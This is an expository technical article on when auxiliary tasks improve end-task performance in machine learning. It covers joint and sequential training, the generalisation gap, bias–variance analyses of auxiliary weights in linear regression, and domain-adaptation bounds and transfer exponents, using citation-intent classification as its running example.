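# When auxiliary tasks improve performance on an end task: the theories, their assumptions and their limits

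## The question and the basic terms

In machine learning, an auxiliary task is one that a model learns only because doing so may improve its performance on another task, called the end task. In the best-known example, developers first train a modern language model to predict words in large amounts of raw text, then adapt it to narrower tasks.

One example of an end task is predicting why a researcher cites an earlier paper, using the words around the citation. *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) sorts 1,969 citations from computational linguistics into six reasons: background, motivation, use of a method or dataset, extension of earlier work, comparison or contrast, and future work. Labeling them took a lot of work, because two trained annotators marked every citation and then settled their disagreements. The standard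 training set has only 1,688 examples.

Unlabeled text costs almost nothing by comparison. In *Should We Be Pre-training?*, Dery, Michel and colleagues (2021) took RoBERTa, a 2019 language model already trained on a large body of text, and also trained it to predict masked, or hidden, words in the same citation passages from the remaining words. This task needs no annotators because the hidden words serve as the answers. The literature offers several explanations of why this training would help a model tell a citation that supplies a method from one that supplies background, and they differ even on what "help" means.

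### Joint and sequential training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower a loss, which measures how bad the model's predictions are. Joint training lowers the losses of both tasks at the same time:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{end}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $\lambda$ is the auxiliary weight. At $\lambda = 0$ the auxiliary task drops out.

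In *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019) used a loss of this form on the same citations, with two other auxiliary tasks: predicting the title of the section a citation appears in, and predicting whether a sentence needs a citation. They tried weights from 0 to 0.3 and, when training on both tasks, chose 0.05 for section titles and 0.1 for the need for a citation. Dery and colleagues used weights that sum to one and weighted the end task and the auxiliary task equally, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 1$.

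So auxiliary weights for the same end task have differed by a factor of twenty. The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the loss it multiplies, which makes this difference less odd. The usual cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. With this loss, guessing blindly gives a loss of about 1.8 when there are six reasons to choose from and about 10.8 when there are 50,000 possible words.

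The two tasks do not share every parameter. In the citation model a large common body turns a passage into a list of numbers, and a small head for each task turns those numbers into a prediction. The body's output is the shared representation. If $b$ stands for the body's parameters and $h$ for a head's, the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{end}}(b, h_{\text{end}}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(b, h_{\text{aux}})$$

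The citation head does not appear in the auxiliary loss, so predicting masked words can affect citation classification only by changing $b$.

Sequential training uses the same two losses one after the other. The first stage, pre-training, lowers $L_{\text{aux}}$ alone and produces a body $b_0$. The second stage, fine-tuning, attaches a new head and lowers $L_{\text{end}}$ alone, starting from $b_0$. The auxiliary loss therefore affects fine-tuning only through the starting point. The starting point can matter because a large network has many parameter settings that fit a small training set about equally well, and where training begins affects which of them it finds. If the end-task loss had a single minimum and training always reached it, pre-training would make no difference to the final network.

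Joint training has three practical advantages over sequential training. The engineer can watch the end-task loss throughout and stop when it levels off, which is impossible during pure pre-training because the citation head does not yet exist. The engineer also does not have to choose an order for the tasks. Finally, two tasks trained jointly can help each other, whereas in a sequence the first task learned cannot benefit from the second. The case for sequential training is mostly economic, because a few institutions pay for pre-training once and everybody else reuses the result. On the citation task, joint training outperformed sequential training, and both outperformed fine-tuning alone. However, RoBERTa had already been pre-trained before any of these runs began, so the "joint" model was also the product of a sequence, with joint training as its last stage.

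### Test error and the generalisation gap

Let $\ell(\theta; z)$ be the loss on a single labelled example $z$ of the end task. The training error is the average over the $n$ examples in the training set, and the test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source:

$$\hat{R}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i), \qquad R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\,[\ell(\theta; z)]$$

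The generalisation gap is the difference $R(\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta)$. A model that has memorised its training examples and learned little else has a low training error, a high test error and a large gap.

Researchers cannot compute the test error exactly, so they estimate it on examples held out of training. The citation task has only 139 of these. If the true error rate is 30%, random sampling of the test examples alone gives the estimate a standard error of about four percentage points. Averaging over training runs with different random seeds reduces the variation from training, but not the variation from which 139 citations ended up in the test set.

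"Generalization error" means the test error in some papers and the gap between test and training error in others. *Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) and *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000), on which much of the subject builds, use it for the test error. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) and *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (2025) use it for the gap. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022), which is specifically about auxiliary tasks, formally defines it as training error minus test error, which reverses the sign of the gap. Some recent work avoids the ambiguity by using the term "generalization gap". When a paper claims that an auxiliary task lowers generalization error, readers therefore need to check the definition, because a smaller gap does not necessarily mean better performance on the end task.

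The table shows how much the two readings can differ. The first three rows are invented, and the last follows from the citation data, in which Cohan and colleagues count 51% of the labels as background. Each reason makes up roughly the same share of the training set as of the test set, so a model that always answers "background" is wrong about 49% of the time on both.

| Model | Training error | Test error | Gap |
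|---|---|---|---|
| End task alone | 2% | 30% | 28 points |
| With a small auxiliary weight | 12% | 30% | 18 points |
| With a larger auxiliary weight | 25% | 34% | 9 points |
| Always answers "background" | 49% | 49% | 0 points |

Between the first row and the second the gap shrinks by ten points and the model classifies new citations no better than before. The auxiliary loss has pulled the shared body away from settings that fit the 1,688 labels almost perfectly, and the whole narrowing comes from worse performance on the training set. In the third row the gap is narrower still and the end task has suffered, which is negative transfer. The last model has no gap to speak of and is useless. (This is one reason to score the task by macro-F1, which averages over the six classes a measure that combines false alarms and misses. Always answering "background" earns about 11 out of 100.)

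Baxter makes the same point about the classical theory: conditions that keep training and test error close together do not guarantee that the test error is small. A short calculation shows what else has to go right. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model and $\theta^*$ the best one in the class considered. The excess risk, the test error above that of the best model, splits into three parts:

$$R(\hat\theta) - R(\theta^*) = \big[R(\hat\theta) - \hat{R}(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[\hat{R}(\hat\theta) - \hat{R}(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\hat{R}(\theta^*) - R(\theta^*)\big]$$

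The first bracket is the gap. The second, which *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) calls the optimization error, compares the trained model with the best one on the training set. The third averages to zero over random training sets, because $\theta^*$ does not depend on which examples were drawn. Bounding the gap alone therefore does not guarantee a small test error, because the second bracket must be controlled too. In the invented example, the first bracket falls by ten points between the first two rows, and the second bracket rises by ten.

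The distinction doesn't matter for networks that fit their training data with zero error both with and without the auxiliary task. The gap between their training and test error equals the test error, so anything that narrows the gap lowers the test error. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (Lippl and Lindsey, 2023) analyses networks of this kind.

### Bias, variance and stochastic gradient descent

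Suppose the annotators had happened to label a different 1,688 citations. The trained model would have come out somewhat different, and its prediction for a given new citation might have changed. Variance is the amount by which predictions move about in this way from one training set to the next. Bias is the distance between the average of those predictions, over all the training sets that might have been drawn, and the best possible prediction. If $f_S(x)$ is the prediction for input $x$ after training on the set $S$, $\bar{f}(x)$ its average over training sets and $f^*(x)$ the best prediction, then for squared error

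$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x) - f^*(x))^2\big] = \big(\bar{f}(x) - f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}_S\big[(f_S(x) - \bar{f}(x))^2\big]$$

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. (Plain misclassification rates do not split so neatly, but the intuition carries over.)

Scarce labels cause high variance. Jurgens and colleagues found only 68 citations about future work in their entire collection, even after searching specifically for rare types, so what a model learns about that class depends heavily on which few dozen examples are in its training set. The model that always answers "background" has no variance, because its predictions are the same whatever the training set, but its bias is very high. An auxiliary task may reduce variance but also bias predictions towards something that suits the auxiliary task better than the end task. Whether performance on the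 end task improves depends on the relative sizes of the two effects.

The procedure that does the training has a part in this too. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, picks a few training examples at random, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on those examples rises fastest), and moves the parameters a small step the opposite way. It repeats this many thousands of times. In joint training each step changes the shared body by

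$$b \leftarrow b - \eta\,\big(g_{\text{end}} + \lambda\, g_{\text{aux}}\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and the two $g$'s are the gradients of the two losses with respect to $b$. The gradients may point in similar directions, or one may undo part of the other's work. Each is also noisy, because it comes from a handful of examples. So an auxiliary task can alter the outcome in two ways: it changes which parameter settings have a low total loss, and it changes the route by which SGD gets to one of them.

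### Where the idea came from

The field was founded on a second meaning of "bias". An inductive bias is anything that leads a learning procedure to prefer some hypotheses over others. Every procedure needs one, because countless rules fit any finite set of examples. Caruana proposed that the training signals of related tasks can supply this bias. A network that learns several tasks through one shared hidden layer will favour internal features that are useful for more than one of them.

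In one of Caruana's experiments, a network learned to predict steering direction, the end task, from simulated road images. It also learned eight auxiliary tasks, such as predicting the position of the road's edges and the number of lanes. These tasks added labels but no new images. The network's steering error on the test set was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone.

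Caruana tested whether a benefit like this came from the content of the auxiliary labels or from a side effect of the extra outputs, such as noise in training or faster learning in the first layer. He shuffled the auxiliary labels at random among the training examples, which leaves the number of outputs and the distribution of labels unchanged but destroys any connection with the end task. The benefit disappeared. Shuffled labels can still use up a network's capacity, so he also compared single-task networks of many sizes and found that capacity did not explain the benefit either. This is good evidence that, for these small networks, the benefit came from the content of the labels, but it does not show that related tasks always help. On a task of ranking pneumonia patients by risk, one added output lowered the error in picking out the safest patients but slightly raised it when the model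 had to select a larger share of patients.

Baxter gave the idea a mathematical form. A learner faces an environment of related tasks, such as recognising each of many handwritten characters. It uses a sample of those tasks to choose a hypothesis space, the set of rules from which it will later pick one for each new task. A good space is small but contains a good rule for most tasks in the environment, and Baxter proved that learning more tasks together can reduce the number of examples needed for each. The citation model has a somewhat different setting, because Dery and colleagues had one fixed end task and chose the auxiliary task by hand, whereas Baxter's tasks come at random from one environment and the aim is to do well on future tasks from it.

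Caruana criticized early published versions of Baxter's theory for not clearly defining what makes tasks related. He also found the theory's worst-case bounds so loose that extra tasks could do harm on some problems without contradicting them. These are serious criticisms, and they also apply to theory from well after the 1990s.

It also suggests three questions to ask of any theory of auxiliary tasks. Does the theory predict lower test error, a smaller gap, faster training, or a need for fewer labels? What must be true of the tasks, the model and the training procedure for that prediction to follow? What experimental result would count against the theory?

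## Auxiliary data as a way to reduce variance

One explanation of why auxiliary tasks help is that they reduce the variance caused by scarce labels, while adding some bias. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning* (Liu, Jung and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact solution to this trade-off in linear regression for any number of auxiliary tasks. Most of what matters already appears in the case of a single auxiliary task.

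### One set of coefficients for both tasks

Each of $N$ training inputs is a list of $d$ numbers and carries two labels, one for the end task and one for the auxiliary task. Caruana's road images had this form, with extra labels but no extra images. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the inputs. The labels follow

$$y_{\text{end}} = X w_{\text{end}} + \varepsilon_{\text{end}}, \qquad y_{\text{aux}} = X w_{\text{aux}} + \varepsilon_{\text{aux}}$$

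where the $w$'s are the true coefficients and the $\varepsilon$'s are independent noise with variances $\sigma^2_{\text{end}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{aux}}$. The learner has only one coefficient vector $w$, which has to serve both tasks, and picks the one that minimises

$$\|Xw - y_{\text{end}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|Xw - y_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

This is joint training with auxiliary weight $\lambda$. If $\hat w_{\text{end}}$ and $\hat w_{\text{aux}}$ are the ordinary least-squares fits to each set of labels alone, the solution is just their weighted average:

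$$\hat w = \frac{\hat w_{\text{end}} + \lambda\, \hat w_{\text{aux}}}{1+\lambda}$$

Each least-squares fit is unbiased, so the average of $\hat w$ over many training sets differs from $w_{\text{end}}$ by $\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}(w_{\text{aux}} - w_{\text{end}})$. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the tasks, defined as the average squared difference between their noise-free labels on a new input. The squared bias is then $\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 D$.

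The variance takes one more step. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ is then $\Sigma^{-1}/(N-d-1)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma$ and summing the diagonal turns this into the factor

$$v = \frac{d}{N-d-1}$$

and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$ adds $v\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error of a single fit. The factor is huge when there are barely more examples than coefficients and falls towards zero as examples accumulate. Because the two sets of noise are independent, their contributions to the average add up with squared weights, and the test error is

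$$E(\lambda) = \underbrace{v\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{end}} + \lambda^2 \sigma^2_{\text{aux}}}{(1+\lambda)^2}}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2 D}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{end}}}_{\text{noise}}$$

The last term is the noise in the test label itself, which no predictor can remove, so the first two terms make up the excess risk. The factor $v$ has to multiply the whole variance term. Only then does setting $\lambda = 0$ give $v\sigma^2_{\text{end}} + \sigma^2_{\text{end}}$, the test error of ordinary least squares. (Liu and colleagues call $E$ the expected generalization error, and they mean the test error, not the gap.)

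### When the auxiliary task helps

The auxiliary task helps when $E(\lambda) < E(0)$. Multiplying through by $(1+\lambda)^2$ and cancelling leaves

$$\lambda\,\big[\,D + v(\sigma^2_{\text{aux}} - \sigma^2_{\text{end}})\,\big] < 2v\,\sigma^2_{\text{end}}$$

This condition is necessary and sufficient. If the auxiliary labels are so much cleaner than the end-task labels that the bracketed term is zero or negative, every weight helps. Otherwise, only weights below a certain threshold help.

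The ceiling is never zero, so in this model every auxiliary task helps at a small enough weight, however unrelated it is. If the auxiliary labels are pure noise, for example, their true coefficients are all zero, so joint training pulls the end-task coefficients slightly towards zero. Shrinking a noisy estimate by a small enough amount lowers its expected error. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large coefficients, gets this effect without any auxiliary labels. An improvement over plain least squares is therefore not evidence that the two tasks are related.

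Suppose $d = 10$, both noise variances are 1, and $D = 0.5$. With 31 examples, $v$ is 0.5, and training on the end task alone gives an excess risk of 0.50. An auxiliary weight of 0.5 cuts the variance to 0.28 and adds 0.06 of squared bias, which lowers the excess risk to 0.33. With 211 examples, $v$ is 0.05. The same weight cuts the variance to 0.028 but still adds 0.056 of squared bias, so the excess risk rises from 0.05 to 0.083.

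| Examples | Excess risk, end task alone | Excess risk at weight 0.5 | Ceiling on helpful weights | Best weight | Excess risk at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.333 |
| 91 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.104 |
| 211 | 0.050 | 0.083 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.046 |

The tasks are the same in every row. At a fixed weight, the auxiliary task reduces excess risk by a third when labels are scarce and increases it by two thirds when they are plentiful, because variance shrinks with more data but bias doesn't. Whether an auxiliary task helps or harms therefore depends on the number of end-task labels. The harm in the last row comes from keeping the old weight, and lowering it to 0.09 produces a gain, though only of 8%. An engineer who tunes the weight on a small pilot set and then collects more labels should tune it again.

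Adding the auxiliary task can only raise the training error on the end task, because least squares on the end task alone already minimises it. With 31 examples, the expected training error rises from 0.68 to 0.80, while the test error falls from 1.50 to 1.33. The theory therefore predicts an improvement on new examples, but the reduction in the generalisation gap overstates it, because part of that reduction comes from the higher training error.

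The dependence on sample size remains when each task has its own inputs. *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this case, pooling all the examples at equal weight. When both tasks draw inputs from the same distribution, pooling any number of auxiliary examples helps if the squared distance is no more than the excess risk of the end task alone. Above a second, higher threshold, no number helps. Between the two thresholds, pooling helps up to a certain number of auxiliary examples and hurts beyond it. With 100 coefficients, 300 end-task examples and a noise variance of 0.25, the thresholds are 0.125 and 0.375. With 1,100 end-task examples they fall to 0.025 and 0.275, so an auxiliary task that helped in any quantity may now hurt if too many of its examples are pooled.

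*Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) has a similar result for sequential training. Copying part of the source solution into the end-task model and holding it fixed helps only when there are few end-task examples relative to the number of parameters. With enough examples, copying hurts performance, which is called negative transfer. Encouraging the end-task model to stay close to the source solution, without fixing any part of it, works better than copying.

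### Choosing the weight

For one auxiliary task the weight that minimises the test error is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{v\,\sigma^2_{\text{end}}}{v\,\sigma^2_{\text{aux}} + D}$$

The numerator, $A$, is the expected squared error of the end-task fit. The denominator, $B$, is the expected squared error of the auxiliary fit when used to predict the end task, so it includes both the auxiliary fit's noise and its distance from the end task. Each fit's weight is inversely proportional to its error. Substituting these weights back gives an excess risk of $AB/(A+B)$, which is always below $A$, but only slightly when $B$ is large relative to $A$.

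With several auxiliary tasks, searching over all the weights directly is a non-convex problem. Liu and colleagues avoid it by separating the total weight $\Lambda$ from the proportions $\alpha_k$ in which the tasks share it. The best proportions minimise

$$f(\alpha) = v \sum_k \alpha_k^2 \sigma_k^2 + D(\alpha)$$

where $D(\alpha)$ is the squared distance from the end task to the mixture of auxiliary tasks. This is a convex quadratic problem that standard software solves, and the best total is then $v\sigma^2_{\text{end}}/f(\alpha)$. What counts is the mixture. Two tasks that differ from the end task by equal amounts in opposite directions have a distance of zero when mixed half and half, although neither is close on its own.

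None of these quantities is known in practice. Liu and colleagues estimate the coefficients by least squares and the noise from what the fits leave unexplained, put the estimates into the formula, and prove that the resulting weights converge to the best ones as $N$ grows. That guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Unless some mixture reproduces the end task exactly, the best total weight itself goes to zero, so a rule that always answered "zero" would converge to it too. (For a single auxiliary task, the estimated weight also approaches the best one in ratio, which is more informative.)

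The distance is harder to estimate when $N$ is small, which is also when auxiliary data matter most. Two noisy estimates lie further apart on average than the true coefficients do. In the example with 31 examples, the estimated squared distance averages about 1.15 instead of 0.5. Using 1.15 errs on the side of caution by lowering the weight on the auxiliary data from 0.50 to 0.30, but here it raises the excess risk only from 0.33 to 0.35.

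Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, had already found this upward bias and proposed a correction that subtracts the part due to noise. They were working on a problem from Google, which had a small, carefully sampled panel of consumers and a potentially much larger panel of volunteers. They also proved that, with at least five coefficients and at least ten more examples than coefficients in the small data set, some estimators that choose the weight from the data have lower expected error than regression on the small data set alone, however biased the large one is. The improvement is greatest when the bias is small. In their simulations with four or fewer coefficients, the advantage did not hold at every level of bias. As with the pure-noise labels, part of the gain is the general benefit of shrinkage.

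*Auxiliary Learning and its Statistical Understanding* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already derived optimal weights for the same shared-input setting, so Liu and colleagues' description of their method as the first weight optimisation strategy for transfer learning in linear regression needs qualifying. Yan, Wang and colleagues address a narrower problem, however, because they allow only unbiased combinations. In the worked example, this restriction would give the auxiliary task a weight of zero unless its coefficients were an exact multiple of the end task's.

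Yan and colleagues allow the two labels on an input to share noise, which Liu and colleagues rule out. For example, an annotator who misreads a passage may well get both labels wrong. If the noise in the two labels has covariance $c$, the right-hand side of the condition for benefit becomes $2v(\sigma^2_{\text{end}} - c)$. When the noise is identical in both labels, that side is zero, and the second label does not help average out the noise.

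Yan and colleagues also simulated how much having to estimate the weights adds to the error. Error fell as they added ten useful auxiliary tasks, then rose steadily as they added useless ones. The correct weight for a useless task was zero, so the rise came from errors in the estimated weights. More auxiliary data would not necessarily fix this. *Reweighting for Transfer Classification* (2026) points out that in classification, even perfect knowledge of the auxiliary data doesn't reveal how they relate to the end task. Learning that relationship takes end-task labels, which are scarce.

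### An analysis in which sample size drops out

*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (Hedges, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion about sample size. It studies sequential training in linear regression with isotropic inputs, which vary equally in every direction, and finds that whether transfer helps does not depend on the number of end-task examples.

The learner first fits the auxiliary task and obtains an estimate $\hat\beta_0$. It then fits the end task while paying a penalty for moving away from that estimate:

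$$\|y_{\text{end}} - X\beta\|^2 + \kappa\,\|\beta - \hat\beta_0\|^2$$

Hedges compares this with ridge regression, which has the same penalty $\kappa$ but measures the distance from zero instead of from $\hat\beta_0$. Both learners therefore damp the end-task noise to exactly the same degree, and that noise cancels from the comparison. What remains is whether $\hat\beta_0$ or zero is the better place to start from. For isotropic Gaussian inputs, the end-task data multiply both distances by the same factor, so transfer helps exactly when

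$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\beta_0 - w_{\text{end}}\|^2 < \|w_{\text{end}}\|^2$$

Neither the number of end-task examples nor their noise appears here.

The disagreement comes from the baseline. Liu and colleagues compare joint training with ordinary least squares, which has no damping at all. In their set-up the auxiliary task supplies the damping, and damping is worth less as data accumulate. Changing the baseline in their formula makes this visible. Suppose the rival learner trains with the same weight $\lambda$ on auxiliary labels that are all zero, and let $S$ be the mean squared size of the noise-free end-task labels. The real auxiliary task then wins exactly when

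$$v\,\sigma^2_{\text{aux}} + D < S$$

The condition no longer depends on the end-task noise or the weight. It depends on sample size only through $v$, because the auxiliary labels in this set-up belong to the same $N$ inputs. More data now make the condition easier to meet.

In the worked example with 31 examples, the left-hand side is 1. If the end task has as much signal as noise, so that $S$ is also 1, a column of zeros lowers the excess risk to 0.33, the same value that the real auxiliary labels give. For deep learning, Hedges's baseline seems fairer, because an engineer who doesn't use the auxiliary task will still use weight decay or stop training early, and these also reduce the effect of noise.

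Hedges's result concerns whether transfer helps, but how much it helps still depends on sample size. As the penalties shrink to zero, the benefit becomes proportional to $(p - n)/p$, where $n$ is the number of end-task examples and $p$ the number of coefficients, so it vanishes as $n$ approaches $p$. The analysis also assumes fewer examples than coefficients, so it applies to the 10,000 examples only if the model has more than 10,000 coefficients.

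Real inputs are rarely isotropic. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) analyses the same two-step procedure for inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others. Auxiliary data can make the error fall at a faster rate as end-task data grow, but this depends on the relative size of the two data sets, even when both tasks have identical true coefficients. If the two tasks' inputs also have the same covariance, the rate improves only if the auxiliary data set grows faster than the end-task one.

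### How far the account reaches

The assumption furthest from practice is the single coefficient vector. It makes sense when both tasks predict the same kind of quantity, such as the same measurement from two instruments. It makes no sense for predicting masked words and reasons for citing a paper, which is why the citation model had separate heads. (Liu and colleagues relax this assumption in a second analysis, of linear networks with a narrow shared layer.)

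The requirement of more examples than coefficients is nearly as serious a limit. RoBERTa has over a hundred million parameters, far more than the citation task has training examples. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) studies linear regression with more coefficients than examples, starting from the smallest coefficients that fit the end-task data perfectly. These coefficients are zero in every direction that the data do not cover. Transfer from a source task can fill in those directions, which may lower the bias, but it also adds the source's noise, so it always raises the variance. This can reverse the usual trade of higher bias for lower variance. The result that auxiliary data reduce variance therefore applies when examples outnumber coefficients, whereas people usually fine-tune large networks with fewer examples than parameters.

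The direct evidence for the formula is also limited to synthetic data. Liu and colleagues simulated 100 examples with 80 coefficients, an auxiliary task at a moderate distance, and end-task noise with a hundred times the variance of the auxiliary noise. The simulated errors closely matched the formula, with small weights reducing error and large ones increasing it. Because the data were linear and Gaussian by design, the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether the account describes neural networks.

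The variance explanation predicts that, at any fixed auxiliary weight that helps, the absolute gain should shrink as end-task data grow. The machine translation results in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Parallel Data on Multilingual Language Models for Low-resource Language Translation* (2024) fit this pattern. The models trained first on text from an auxiliary domain and then on text from the target domain. With 1,000 target sentences, raising the auxiliary data from 1,000 to 25,000 sentences consistently helped. With 25,000 target sentences, none of the methods significantly beat ordinary fine-tuning.

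*Learning Beyond Limits* (2025) found the reverse for the task of splitting words into their meaningful parts in languages with little data. When models were trained on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each language's examples, multitask learning gave some benefit even at the smallest size, but the benefit generally grew with more data. Variance reduction as Liu and colleagues describe it cannot produce that pattern, so something else must have contributed to the gains.

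## Distance between tasks and the limits of pooling data

In linear regression, the distance between two tasks is the distance between their true coefficients. Learning theory also has more general measures that require no assumptions about how inputs produce labels. Given a class $H$ of classifiers, they measure how well a classifier's error on the auxiliary task predicts its error on the end task.

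### The domain-adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result of this kind. Their setting, domain adaptation, has one yes-or-no question and two sources of inputs. The question might be whether a product review is positive, with book reviews as the auxiliary task and clothing reviews as the end task. If $R_{\text{aux}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{end}}(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ on the two tasks, then every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

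$$R_{\text{end}}(h) \le R_{\text{aux}}(h) + \Delta + J$$

where

$$\Delta = \max_{h',h''\in H}\Big|\Pr_{\text{aux}}[h'(x)\ne h''(x)] - \Pr_{\text{end}}[h'(x)\ne h''(x)]\Big|, \qquad J = \min_{h'\in H}\big[R_{\text{aux}}(h') + R_{\text{end}}(h')\big]$$

Training on the auxiliary task lowers $R_{\text{aux}}(h)$. The divergence $\Delta$ depends only on the inputs. Two classifiers in $H$ may disagree on a different share of the book reviews than of the clothing reviews, and $\Delta$ is the largest such difference across all pairs. The joint error $J$ also depends on the labels. It is the lowest total error that a single classifier can have on the two tasks, so if it is large, no classifier does well on both.

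To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves $J$. On the end task, the error rate of $h$ is at most the error rate of $h^*$ plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring that disagreement on the auxiliary inputs instead changes it by at most $\Delta$. On the auxiliary inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most $R_{\text{aux}}(h) + R_{\text{aux}}(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

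An engineer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell which task an input came from. If the best such classifier in $H$ is wrong a fraction $e$ of the time, $\Delta$ is at least about $1 - 2e$. If a classifier can tell book reviews from clothing reviews 80% of the time, $\Delta$ is at least about 0.6, and the bound then allows an error rate above 60%, which is worse than guessing. Ben-David and colleagues had this problem with real reviews. With clothing as the end task, the estimated distance to book and DVD reviews was well above one half. They instead used how the bound varies with the mixture of auxiliary and end-task data. The mixture that minimised an approximation to the bound also gave low test error.

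The joint error is harder to estimate because this usually requires some labelled end-task data, and anyone with enough data to estimate it accurately would hardly need the auxiliary task (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020). *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) also notes that the bound covers only binary classification and that the maximum in $\Delta$ may be hard to compute.

Even with every term known exactly, the bound can be far too pessimistic. *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2020) gives an example in which each input is a number and the right answer is "yes" above 0.5. End-task inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and auxiliary inputs between 0 and 2. The class $H$ contains every rule that answers "yes" above some cut-off. No rule has more than twice the error on the end task that it has on the auxiliary task, so an auxiliary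 error of 1% guarantees an end-task error of at most 2%. But the rules with cut-offs at 0 and 1 disagree on all of the end-task inputs and only half of the auxiliary ones, so $\Delta$ is 0.5 and the bound guarantees only that the end-task error is at most 51%. More auxiliary data cannot bring the bound below 50%, because $\Delta$ does not depend on the number of examples.

A high bound isn't evidence of negative transfer, because an upper limit on the end-task error doesn't show that the auxiliary data raised that error.

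The same problem affects a rule that Ben-David and colleagues derive for when to drop the auxiliary data. They bound the error of a classifier trained on a weighted mixture of both data sets. The bound is lowest with zero weight on the auxiliary data once the number of end-task labels exceeds $d/(\Delta+J)^2$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible $H$ is. With $d = 1{,}601$ and a total distance $\Delta+J$ of 0.715, values chosen to resemble their review data, the auxiliary data gets zero weight above about 3,130 end-task labels, even if there is an infinite amount of it.

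In the regression that Liu and colleagues solved exactly, the best weight is never zero. When the weight $w$ is small, the bound includes a penalty proportional to $w$, while the exact squared error includes one proportional to $w^2$, which is negligible by comparison. So auxiliary data stop improving the bound at 3,130, but they may still improve the classifier beyond that point.

### The transfer exponent

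Hanneke and Kpotufe replace the added distance with an exponent. Let $\mathcal{E}_{\text{aux}}(h)$ and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{end}}(h)$ be the excess risks of $h$ on the two tasks. The auxiliary task has transfer exponent $\rho$ to the end task if, for some constant $C$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{end}}(h) \le C\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{aux}}(h)^{1/\rho}$$

The smallest such $\rho$ is the most informative. Cutting the auxiliary excess risk by a factor of 100 cuts the limit on the end-task excess risk by a factor of 100 when $\rho = 1$, but only by a factor of 10 when $\rho = 2$. In both cases the limit can reach zero, which is impossible when $\Delta$ is positive.

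If the best auxiliary classifier is not also best for the end task, the exponent is infinite. *Model Zoo* (2021) explains that auxiliary data can still lower the end-task error in that case, but only down to the best auxiliary classifier's error on the end task.

Unlike $\Delta$, the exponent can differ between the two directions. Suppose the right cut-off is 0 and the end-task inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The auxiliary inputs have the same density below 0, but above 0 their density rises in proportion to the distance from 0, so few of them fall just above the cut-off. A rule whose cut-off is too high by $t$ is wrong on $t/2$ of the end-task inputs but on only $t^2/2$ of the auxiliary ones. At $t = 0.1$, the error rates are 5% and 0.5%. The exponent from the auxiliary task to the end task is therefore 2. In the other direction it is 1, because no rule with a cut-off between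 −1 and 1 has a higher error rate on the auxiliary task than on the end task.

In this example, without label noise, it takes about $m^2$ auxiliary examples to match the accuracy from $m$ end-task examples. With $n$ auxiliary examples, the nearest one above the cut-off typically lies at a distance $t$ where $nt^2/2$ is about 1. The learned cut-off may then be off by about $\sqrt{2/n}$, so the end-task error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/m$ for $m$ end-task examples. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove more generally that if label noise is similar in both tasks, $n$ auxiliary examples are about as useful as $n^{1/\rho}$ end-task examples, leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors.

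| End-task examples to match | Auxiliary examples needed at exponent 1 | Auxiliary examples needed at exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,688 | 1,688 | about 2.8 million |

At exponent 1, one auxiliary example equals one end-task example. At exponent 2 there is no fixed rate of exchange. Matching 100 end-task examples takes 100 auxiliary examples for each, and matching a set as large as the citation training set takes 1,688 for each. (Exponents below 1 also occur, for instance when auxiliary inputs crowd around the cut-off. An auxiliary example is then worth more than an end-task one.)

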